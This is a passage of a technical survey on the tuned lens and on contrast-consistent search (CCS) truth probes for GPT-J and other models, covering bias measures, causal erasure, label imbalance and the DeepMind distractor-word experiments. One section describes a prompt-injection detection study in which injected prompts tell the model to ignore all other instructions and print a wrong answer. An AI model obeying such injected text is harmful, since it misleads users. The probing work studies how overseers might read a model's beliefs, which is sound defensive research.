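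A lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the final layer's probability for each token $v$ over the whole dataset, do the same for the lens, and compare the two averages:

$$p(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(v \mid x_{<t})\big],\qquad q_l(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[q_l(v \mid x_{<t})\big],\qquad \text{bias}_l = D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l).$$

Suppose the final layer assigns "yes" a probability of 90% at one position and 10% at another, for an average of 50%. A lens that assigns 50% at both positions has zero bias, even though it does not distinguish between them. A lens that assigns 80% at both has a bias of 0.32 bits.

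On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even when the last block was kept. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about a sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives them, using a geometric mean weighted by the model's average probability for each token. The bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is only 0.0068 bits, although the larger model is 75 times the size. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo.

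Belrose and colleagues connect this to the idea that successive layers update a belief. A rational believer's updates should not be predictable. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30% today, but expects on average to put it at 60% tomorrow, already has reason to raise the figure. Someone who knew of this pattern could profit by betting against the forecaster. Likewise, if a lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% and the model's final average is a correct 4%, a bet that pays a dollar whenever "the" comes next would cost an average of one cent at the lens's odds and return an average of four cents.

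The argument is a good reason not to treat the logit lens's trajectory on GPT-Neo as a series of rational beliefs. It gives less support to treating the tuned lens's trajectory as one. Training pushes the tuned lens towards the right averages, so its low bias comes partly from the method. The measure also averages over all contexts, so a lens could give "the" too much probability after verbs and too little after prepositions and still show no bias. A rational believer's updates would also have to be unpredictable within each of those contexts.

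### Causal basis extraction

Like a probe, a translator could score well by relying on features that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens and erased them from the model.

They call the search *causal basis extraction*. It takes a direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces the hidden state's position along $v$ with the average position over the dataset:

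$$r(h, v) = h + \big(\bar{h}\cdot v - h\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

They use the average because, as with attention heads, setting a value to zero could do unrelated damage. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, here the tuned lens, is the average change in its output:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big].$$

The search finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

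At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is causal evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses.

The reverse held less well. Erasing even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model depends on some information that the lens hardly uses. One likely reason is that Belrose and colleagues erased each direction at every position at once. Attention in the model's later layers can carry the effect from one position to another, while the lens decodes each position separately.

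The correlation may partly reflect how much the hidden states vary along each direction. Erasing a direction with a lot of variation changes the state more, which would tend to affect almost any function of it. Also, only six layers follow layer 18, so the correlation of 0.89 may not hold for early layers or for a model with 44 layers.

### Stimulus-response alignment

Belrose and colleagues also asked whether a change to the hidden state moves the lens's prediction and the model's prediction in the same direction, because both can change a great deal while moving in opposite directions. They call the change in the lens's prediction the stimulus and the change in the model's prediction the response.

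For each token $i$, let $s_i$ be the change in the logarithm of its probability under the lens, minus the weighted average change over all tokens. Let $r_i$ be the same quantity for the model's output. The alignment is the cosine

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i r_i^2}}.$$

The weights $w_i$ are the model's original probabilities, so thousands of rare tokens don't dominate the result. Suppose the weights are equal and the lens's changes for "Paris", "London" and "the" are 1, −1 and 0, while the model's are 2, −1 and −1. The alignment is then $3/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{6}) \approx 0.87$. It would be 1 if the changes were identical and −1 if they were exactly opposite.

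For each lens, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another randomly chosen input, one position at a time. The model itself produced the replacement values, so the altered state should be less unusual than one with values set to zero.

On the 12-layer Pythia 160M, alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. It rose with depth for both lenses, as expected, since fewer layers remained to alter the effect. The higher alignment supports the tuned lens, but the difference is modest, and GPT-NeoX-20B has about 125 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M. Later work questions more broadly whether a good lens reading reveals the model's own intermediate steps.

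### False examples, prompt injection and difficulty

Halawi and colleagues had used the logit lens to show that false examples affect predictions from some middle layers less than they affect the full model's output. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens works poorly. On SICK, an inference dataset with three labels, calibrated accuracy under false examples reached about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

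On GPT-J, SICK was the only dataset where decoding a middle layer with the logit lens gave no improvement. The new result might mean that the logit lens missed an improvement there, but it comes from different models, and its figures are the peak over all layers instead of the score at one fixed layer. Running a tuned lens on GPT-J would test this directly.

Belrose and colleagues next tried to detect prompt injection on Pythia 12B. To make the injected prompts, they added an instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the possible answers at every layer, then gave these trajectories to two standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts.

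Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The better of the two programs scored at or near 1 on five of nine tasks with the tuned lens, but with the logit lens the better program reached 1 on only one of those five.

A simpler baseline measures how far a prompt's hidden state at one middle layer lies from those of normal prompts. It matched the better tuned-lens detector on six tasks and beat it on two, including MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, where it scored 1.00 against 0.74. The tuned lens did better only on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where it scored 0.81 against 0.57. The results show that injection changes the trajectory, but they give little reason to use the trajectory rather than the simpler baseline to detect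 injection.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether harder questions take more layers. They defined *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the lens's top answer stops changing. Their measure of difficulty was how late in training Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PIQA. The correlation was higher than with the logit lens on eight tasks. On QQP, a set of paired questions, the tuned lens gave 0.59 and the logit lens gave −0.34.

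The depth at which a model settles on an answer is a much weaker guide to whether that answer is wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used tuned lenses on five newer models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. Wrong answers tended to settle later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

Researchers can also convert a model's weights into lists of related tokens, but the translators were less useful for this. On a small Pythia model, Belrose and colleagues scored how similar the listed tokens were for real weights and for shuffled ones. The gap between real and shuffled weights was larger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens for five of the eight kinds of weights. In preliminary tests on larger models, both lenses did poorly.

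### Released lenses and the evidence for each claim

The trained lens for GPT-NeoX-20B is public on Hugging Face, which dates the upload to 15 March 2023 (Hugging Face, 2023). It belongs to AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* collection, which also has lenses for Pythia but none for GPT-J. Making one for GPT-J would require training 28 translators with about 16.8 million parameters each, or 470 million in total.

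Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a 2026 successor that uses the later layers' average linear effect, is also available ready-made for 36 models on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. More elaborate lenses do not always predict better, though. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on the smallest GPT-2.

Even in the August 2025 version of the tuned lens paper, GPT-NeoX-20B appears only in the perplexity comparison. The table lists the models used to support each main claim.

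| Claim about the tuned lens or the hidden states | Models | Includes GPT-NeoX-20B? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity than the logit lens | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM | Yes |
| Lower bias than the logit lens | GPT-Neo 2.7B | No |
| Representations drift with depth | Pythia 12B | No |
| Translators work at nearby layers | Pythia 12B | No |
| Lenses still work after fine-tuning | LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B | No |
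| Each layer moves the state towards lower loss | Pythia 6.9B | No |
| Directions that matter to the lens matter to the model | Pythia 410M | No |
| Lens and model respond to changes in similar ways | Pythia 160M | No |
| Earlier layers resist false examples better | BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | No |
| Trajectories reveal prompt injection | Pythia 12B | No |
| Examples learned late in training settle at later layers | Pythia 12B | No |

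## 2023: the truth probe re-tested on GPT-J

In March 2023, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger re-ran CCS on GPT-J and UnifiedQA. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger confirmed that one probe can work across several datasets. But Roger also found that CCS picks one of at least 20 directions that classify about equally well, and that on GPT-J, adding a few words after the answer could make the probe much less accurate. Later that year, Scott Emmons argued that CCS's accuracy comes almost entirely from the contrast pairs rather than from its loss. A team at EleutherAI tried to build a better probe, with little success.

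### Only the datasets a model can solve

Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels on the model's last layer is at least 90% accurate. This is a strict rule for GPT-J, since such probes average 78% over the ten datasets that Burns and colleagues used. IMDB, a set of film reviews, was among the datasets that passed. The experiments therefore show how CCS behaves on GPT-J when a probe trained with labels can easily extract the right answer from the hidden state. Roger used ten random seeds throughout and, like Burns and colleagues, normally took GPT-J's hidden states from the last layer.

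In CCS's favour, a single probe trained on all of a model's datasets together did about as well as separate probes. Burns and colleagues' averages for GPT-J could have come from a probe that worked on only a few datasets. Roger scored each dataset separately, which rules this out for the datasets GPT-J can solve. The datasets all consist of standard questions followed by a right or wrong answer, so it is still unknown whether the same direction would separate true from false in ordinary prose.

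### Probes with no training

Roger measured the accuracy of CCS's random starting directions before any training and found that they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets.

Part of this comes from scoring each probe on the better of its two labellings, and the rest comes from the hidden states. CCS outputs "Yes" when its averaged estimate $\tilde p$ is above 0.5, which happens exactly when $p^+ > p^-$. Both probabilities use the same weights $\theta$ and constant $b$, so $b$ cancels and the output depends only on the sign of $\theta^{\top}c_i$, where $c_i$ is the difference between the two normalised states.

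Suppose each difference is a fixed vector $m$ when the answer is "Yes" and $-m$ when it is "No", plus noise spread over many dimensions. Let $r$ be the length of $m$ divided by the typical length of the noise. A random direction, scored on its better labelling, then has an average accuracy of about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}.$$

This equals 75% when $r = 1$, meaning the right answer accounts for half of all the variation in the differences. If it accounted for only 5%, random directions would average 57%. So on the easy datasets, one of the largest differences between the pairs is probably the right answer, or something that coincides with it, such as whether the last word fits the tone of a review.

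Burns drew a similar conclusion in a reply to Roger, taking the high accuracy of random probes as further evidence that accurate directions are easy to find. Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger had described the advantage of CCS over random probes as real but not huge, and Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors.

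Both agreed that later work should compare trained probes with untrained ones instead of with random guessing. GPT-J originally scored 61.7%, which is 11.7 points above chance, but nobody has established how much of that lead came from training the probe. Burns and colleagues did not measure untrained probes, and Roger measured them only on datasets the model can solve.

### Twenty probes at right angles

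Burns had guessed that a model represents only a few truth-like features, in which case a few extra facts would be enough to pick out the model's own belief. Roger tested this with *recursive CCS*, a procedure that Nora Belrose had suggested. It trains a probe as usual, then a second whose direction must be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on.

After 20 rounds, the probes trained on all datasets together were slightly less accurate than at the start. The decline was smallest on UnifiedQA, where removing the original CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. GPT-J's probes lost somewhat more accuracy.

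Roger concluded that it may be hard to find the direction that corresponds to the model's beliefs. Sums of good probes are often good probes too, after some rescaling. If each of the 20 probes can be included in the sum or left out, there are $2^{20}$ candidates, about a million, and choosing one takes 20 yes-or-no facts.

Burns replied that the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that the number of directions matters less than whether they classify differently. In a space of thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate the same two well-separated clusters and sort the points identically. If the 20 probes all classify the same way, they amount to a single feature.

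The accuracy figures for UnifiedQA partly support Burns. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time can disagree on at most 17% of two-answer questions, because they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. But this limit also makes these datasets poorly suited to finding differences between probes. A probe for truth and a probe for what people believe would also agree on nearly all the questions. Deciding between Burns and Roger would require questions on which the candidate features give different answers.

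Roger found that CCS probes trained on the same dataset from different random starts ended up pointing in similar directions on UnifiedQA, and on GPT-J with IMDB. Roger considers a cosine similarity of 0.4 large for GPT-J. It is well above the roughly 0.016 typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but it still corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

### Removing the difference of means

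Roger next used the labels to compute the average normalised state of the true texts and that of the false ones, then removed the direction between the two averages from every hidden state. Afterwards, both CCS and the probe trained with labels were about 50% accurate. Removing this one direction had left nothing that a linear probe could use, whereas removing CCS's own direction had lowered accuracy on UnifiedQA by only one point.

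Roger took this to mean that the data are not inherently redundant and that CCS is inefficient at locating the information. A commenter, Alex Mennen, objected that highly redundant data would behave the same way. Four invented statements with three numbers each are enough to check the objection.

| Statement | Hidden state | First number removed | Difference of means removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) | (0, 0.9, 1.0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
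| B, true | (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) | (0, 1.1, 1.0) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |
| C, false | (−1.1, −0.9, −1.0) | (0, −0.9, −1.0) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |
| D, false | (−0.9, −1.1, −1.0) | (0, −1.1, −1.0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |

Each of the three numbers separates true from false perfectly, so the states contain three copies of the same information, along three directions at right angles. Removing the first number, as in a round of recursive CCS, leaves two copies. The averages of the true and false states are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), so the difference of means weights all three numbers equally. Removing that direction makes A identical to D and B identical to C, so no classifier of any kind can do better than chance.

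Mennen was therefore right that the experiment cannot show a lack of redundancy. Roger accepted that the original definition of redundancy had been ungenerous, but kept the narrower claim that redundancy does not prevent a single direction from containing all the linear information. Burns read the result more hopefully, as a sign that there is really just one truth-like feature. The example is consistent with that reading because its three probes always agree, but three distinct features that happened to agree on these four statements would produce the same table.

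Another commenter used artificial data to show that the collapse to 50% may have more to do with linear algebra than with language models. A linear classifier often can barely separate two groups that have the same average. Roger agreed that the argument isn't specific to neural networks, but noted exceptions when the data contain outliers. For instance, true statements with the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 and false ones with −1, −1, −1 and 3 both average zero, yet a threshold at zero still classifies six of the eight correctly.

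This affects how researchers can test whether GPT-J *uses* what a probe has found. If they erase the CCS direction and GPT-J's answers stay the same, the model might not be using information about truth, or it might be getting that information from the remaining directions. Burns agreed that CCS is unsuited to such erasure experiments, and thought that ordinary supervised probes probably are too. As a possible fix, Burns suggested sorting the texts by CCS's predictions and taking the difference between the two groups' averages, which would need no labels.

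### A test loss worse than a constant guess

A probe that has found a truth-like feature should have a low CCS loss on new questions. The natural benchmark is a probe that ignores its input and gives every text the same probability $p$. Its loss is

$$p^2 + (2p - 1)^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1.$$

The derivative, $10p - 4$, is zero at $p = 0.4$, where the loss is $0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2$. Roger found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a test loss above 0.2, which is worse than the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input.

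The probes were still accurate, but they were overconfident and often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. For example, if the answer to a question is "Yes" and the probe gives $p^+ = 0.99$ and $p^- = 0.90$, the consistency loss is $(0.99 - 0.10)^2 \approx 0.79$ and the confidence loss is $0.90^2 = 0.81$. The total is 1.60, eight times the benchmark, yet the probe correctly answers "Yes" because $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. If one pair in seven looked like this and the other six were perfect, the average loss would be 0.23 and every answer would be right.

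Roger attributes the high test loss to overfitting. GPT-J's probe has 4,097 parameters, and most datasets supply 600 training questions, so the probe can lower its training loss partly by fitting peculiarities of the training pairs. CCS already includes a mild penalty on large weights. Roger found that without this penalty, the test loss became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. An early chart in the original paper shows UnifiedQA's probabilities clustering near 0 and 1, but it was made from the training questions. On test questions there was also a bump around 0.5, where the probe gave inconsistent probabilities to the two opposite answers.

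Burns acknowledged that the chart should have been labelled, but did not think the distinction between training and test questions was essential. CCS needs no labels, so anyone who wants answers to very hard questions can include them in the training data. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way of getting answers, but a weaker defence of the idea that CCS finds truth by its logical structure, because a probe that gives contradictory answers to new questions has not learned a consistent feature. One commenter noted that the gap between the two sets of questions is a good reason to have a test set.

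### Words after the answer

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the probe reads the hidden state at the last token, which is always part of the answer. Roger added various endings after the answer. A property of the whole statement, such as its truth, should still be detectable a few words later.

The endings made no difference on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J's last layer, a full stop was harmless, but "That's right!" and "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. CCS was considerably more robust to these endings after layer 20 of 28. Without an ending, the two layers gave about the same accuracy, so the original experiments could not have revealed the problem.

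Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds abstract features in its middle layers and then uses them up to predict the next token. The truth of the answer may affect what comes after "Yes", but it matters less after "That's right!", where the last layers may discard it.

In Roger's tests, the probe trained with labels still did well on the last layer, whatever the ending, and Roger could not explain why. This counts against the idea that the last layers discard the truth of the answer, since the labelled probe should then have failed as well. More likely, the information is still there but no longer stands out, so a search without labels finds some other difference between the two texts. That would also fit the wide gap between CCS and the labelled probe in GPT-J's original scores.

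Roger advised researchers to use intermediate layers when applying CCS to GPT-style models, and to prefer UnifiedQA for clean results. Burns mostly agreed but also recommended T5 or plain DeBERTa, because UnifiedQA's extra training in answering questions might make truth unusually prominent.

### Errors in the released code

The CCS code had two public versions, a zip archive with the code used for the published experiments and a separate version on GitHub. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists mistakes in both, along with some questionable practices. The table sorts them by whether they could have changed GPT-J's published score of 61.7%.

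| Error | Where | Effect on GPT-J's score |
|---|---|---|
| A space and an end-of-text token added after GPT-J's answers | Zip archive | Possible, because the probe reads the last token |
| Averages for normalisation taken before splitting off the test questions | General practice | Probably small: the averages include test questions but not their labels |
| Rescaling by the length of the vectors, not number by number as described | General practice | Possible, though Burns and colleagues found rescaling less important than subtracting averages |
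| The constant $b$ included in the random starting vector | General practice | Negligible, as it is one of 4,097 numbers |
| Training questions used for the chart of probabilities | Paper | None: the chart is for UnifiedQA |
| Faulty dataset option, misspelt setting, missing folders | Zip archive | None: these stop the program or the published command from working |
| No sigmoid in the linear probe, wrong indentation in the training loop, no rescaling by default, and three errors in handling data, settings and probe set-up | GitHub | None, if the score came from the zip archive |

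The wrong ending is the serious error. GPT-J learned to treat the end-of-text token as a boundary between unrelated documents, so knowing whether the preceding answer is true helps little in predicting the text after the token. Roger's results with other endings suggest that this could have made CCS less accurate. If so, the published score is too low.

The published scores do not show whether the ending affected GPT-J's results. GPT-J's CCS score is 61.7% in both the original and the revised results, so either the ending made no difference or Burns and colleagues did not repeat that test. GPT-J's two clustering scores rose by about one point in the revision, but so did RoBERTa's, which the GPT-J ending could not have affected.

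### Contrast pairs or the loss

Roger's results left open which part of CCS produces its accuracy. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) reports that researchers usually attributed it to the method's search for logical consistency. Emmons thought it came from the step before that search, the construction of contrast pairs.

The evidence was already in the original paper, where CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models. Splitting the differences between the pairs along their top principal component gave 69.2%, and bimodal salience search gave 69.8%. Emmons describes these as 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. Guessing scores 50%, so comparing margins above chance is more informative, and the two alternatives reach 91% and 93% of CCS's margin. On GPT-J, in the revised figures, the principal component method reaches 92% of CCS's margin and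 bimodal salience search slightly exceeds CCS.

The one large exception is T0, which the averages leave out. On T0, the principal component scored 65.3% in the revised figures and CCS scored 77.6%. Bimodal salience search reached 79.0%, so even this gap does not show that CCS's particular loss is needed.

Emmons also suggested that the small remaining gap might come from the constant $b$, which CCS has and the alternatives lack. But as shown above, the constant cancels when CCS compares the two halves of a pair, so it can affect the answers only by changing which direction training finds.

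The near-tie is less of a coincidence than it seems, as Belrose had shown Emmons. Let $X$ be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and $Y$ the score of the "No" text. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so the variance that the principal component maximises is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If two questions are scored (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the variance is 4. It falls to 0.04 if the scores are consistent but close to zero, as in (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and to zero if they are far from zero but inconsistent, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

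So Emmons's comparison shows that CCS's formula can be replaced, but not that confidence and consistency are irrelevant, since the principal component rewards both. Fry and colleagues (2023) got a compatible result with a different loss in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. At one setting, the loss led to nearly the same probe weights as CCS, and at a better setting it seemed to give slightly higher accuracy. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later got similar accuracy by rewriting CCS as an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution and needs no repeated random starts.

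If CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs, their weaknesses matter more than those of the loss. One weakness is a hidden dependence on balanced data. Burns and colleagues chose their questions so that each answer was right half the time, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs perform worse when the training questions lack this balance.

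Subtracting the averages explains at least part of this. Suppose truth adds 1 to a hidden state, falsehood subtracts 1, and "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions. The average "Yes" text then has a truth value of 0.8 and the average "No" text −0.8. After subtraction, the two texts in a pair differ by only 0.4 when the answer is "Yes", and by 3.6 in the other direction when it is "No". The variance of these differences along the truth direction is 1.44, compared with 4 for balanced questions, so an unrelated feature needs much less variance to become the top principal component.

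### Repairs for models like GPT-J

In mid-2023 Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models such as GPT-J, which predict each token from the ones before it. Following changes that Belrose and Alex Mallen had made at EleutherAI, they improved CCS's performance on such models. They also studied the effect of putting several worked examples in the prompt.

To find out where CCS adds anything, they compared it with early exit, the method Halawi and colleagues had applied to GPT-J with false examples in the prompt. Early exit is a natural comparison because it also reads intermediate layers and needs no trained probe. If it answers as well as CCS from the same layer, searching separately for a truth direction gains nothing on that task. Comparing the earlier published scores for GPT-J cannot settle this, because Halawi and colleagues used prompts with up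 to 40 examples, Burns and colleagues used none, and the datasets only partly overlap.

*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that includes EleutherAI's changes. The package's version of CCS uses a different optimiser to train faster, and learns a rescaling of the probe's output that determines which side counts as true. The usual form of this rescaling, Platt scaling, needs labelled examples, so solving the sign problem this way makes the method slightly less independent of labels.

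The package also includes a new probe, VINC, which starts from the principal-component method and adds a further condition: paraphrases of a statement should get the same score. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" are either both true or both false. A later version, VINC-S, can use labels as well. EleutherAI defines it as the direction $w$ of length 1 that maximises

$$w^{\top}\big(\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\big)\,w.$$

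Each matrix $A$ measures one property of the scores along $w$. The confidence term rewards scores that vary widely between statements, and the invariance term penalises variation among paraphrases. The consistency term rewards opposite scores for the two halves of a pair. Where labels are available, the supervision term rewards a wide gap between the average scores of true and false statements. The Greek letters are weights that the researcher chooses. The best direction is the combined matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so it can be computed directly, without the random starts that make CCS's results vary from run to run.

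The team also replaced the subtraction of averages with LEACE, a procedure that erases whatever a linear probe could use to tell which answer a text ends in. They applied it to the choice of paraphrase too, so that the probe could not rely on the wording.

VINC-S was tested on the Quirky Models benchmark, which has 12 tasks and models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". The probes were trained on easy questions with Alice, then tested on telling true from false on harder questions with Bob. This is closer to the purpose of CCS than the original datasets, because the probes have to identify the truth when the model's output is wrong.

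The gains were small. The best settings scored an AUROC of 0.648 with one set of prompt templates, averaged over all layers, where 0.5 is chance. The difference of means, which uses only labels, scored 0.63, and the original principal-component method scored 0.611. EleutherAI called the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". The probes may have been at a disadvantage because they read hidden states at the answer token. The benchmark's training had not prepared the models for that position. The published averages include no separate figure for GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B.

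The best settings all included the confidence term and gave no weight to consistency, which lowered the average when the team added it. The team still scored each statement by the difference between the two halves of its contrast pair, and found that good performance often depended on this. These results are relevant to Emmons's argument because the pairs were useful on this benchmark even though explicitly rewarding opposite scores was not.

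## Late 2023 onwards: whether the direction found is the model's belief

If the accuracy of CCS comes mostly from the contrast pairs, the feature it finds should depend on what differs most clearly between the two halves of a pair. In late 2023 a Google DeepMind team tested this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature, and found that probes often detected a fictional character's opinion instead of the right answer. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier, after finding that truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". The best opposing evidence comes from EleutherAI, where probes recovered right answers from models trained to give wrong ones. None of the three groups tested GPT-J.

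### Zero loss for any feature

The first theorem starts with any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. The rule can be as silly as "1 if the question begins with a vowel". Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the value of the rule and the "No" text the opposite:

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h.$$

The consistency loss is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0.$$

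The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of $h$ and $1-h$. Since $h$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two is always 0, so this loss is also zero. Both losses are squares, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer to the question is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}[h + h] = h.$$

With the vowel rule, the probe outputs "Yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?", and its loss is the lowest possible. A real probe's sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but it can get arbitrarily close.

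The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any trained probe can be modified to give any chosen list of answers. The modified probe keeps the original probabilities where they already give the chosen answer, and elsewhere replaces $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$. For example, a pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" (0.85) to "No" (0.15) but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01.

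The original confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. The DeepMind team considered this an unmotivated quirk and used a symmetric version:

$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\; p^-,\; 1-p^+,\; 1-p^-\}^2.$$

This gives 0.01 before and after the swap. So under the symmetric loss, for any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss.

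### What a linear probe would need

The theorems allow a probe to be any function of the text, whereas CCS trains a linear probe on hidden states. The DeepMind team acknowledge that a linear probe may not be able to express these arbitrary functions, and that training may not find them.

A feature of the question alone, such as whether it begins with a vowel, is not enough for a linear probe, because it has the same value in both halves of a contrast pair and cancels when CCS compares them. The hidden state would have to represent a combination that is true when the question begins with a vowel and the text ends in "Yes", or when neither holds. This combination is the negation of an exclusive or (XOR), and a probe can read either one off the same direction. Truth has the same form in a contrast pair, since a text is true if the right answer and the text's ending are both "Yes" or both "No".

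A linear probe cannot find the XOR of two features if the model only represents each feature separately. If each feature is a number, +1 or −1, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The XOR is true at one pair of opposite corners and false at the other, and no straight line separates the two pairs. The model has to represent a third number for a linear probe to find the XOR.

The LessWrong discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* was about whether models represent such XORs. A sceptic of the DeepMind results put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, some of them containing "not", and trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B. The probes were almost perfect at detecting the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", which has no obvious use. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, they did no better than 75%, the accuracy a probe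 gets by detecting whether at least one of the features is present, since this matches the XOR in three cases out of four.

Other results were weaker. One commenter, using a different model, got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. Another found that on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, probes passed 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

One explanation offered in the discussion is interference, in which a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. This could mislead CCS. Suppose film-review prompts end in "positive" or "negative", followed by an irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed". Suppose also that the answer word shifts the hidden state more when followed by "Banana" than by "Shed".

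| Text ends in | Hidden state | After subtracting the average for that answer |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| positive. Shed | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| negative. Banana | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| negative. Shed | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of the answer word, but it leaves the part of that effect that depends on the irrelevant word. The two values in each pair are now opposite, as CCS requires, and their signs depend only on whether the prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed".

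XORs also matter for probes trained with labels. A model might store truth as ±1 along one axis, and the XOR of truth and topic as ±$s$ along another. If all the training statements are about geography, the two values always have the same sign, and the difference of means weights the axes 1 to $s$. On a new topic the values have opposite signs, so the scores shrink from $\pm(1+s^2)$ to $\pm(1-s^2)$. The probe still works if $s$ is small and fails completely if $s = 1$. In LLaMA-2-13B, the simple features accounted for much more of the variation than their XOR did, which may be why linear probes often transfer to new data.

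### Banana, Shed and Alice

The DeepMind team tested three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla is the closest of the three to GPT-J because both generate text by continuation. The team took Chinchilla's hidden states from layer 30 of 80. They trained CCS from 50 random starts and reported all of them, not just the one with the lowest loss.

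In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. On Chinchilla, every unsupervised method then classified the reviews with chance accuracy (50%). The principal component and k-means, a standard clustering method, mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy and others did not, although the probes differed only in their random initialization. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the review's sentiment.

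The effect of the added words depended on how prominent truth already was in the hidden states. On DBpedia, the topic dataset, Chinchilla's hidden states still differed more by whether the answer was right than by the added words, and the principal component and k-means still found that difference. The added words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL.

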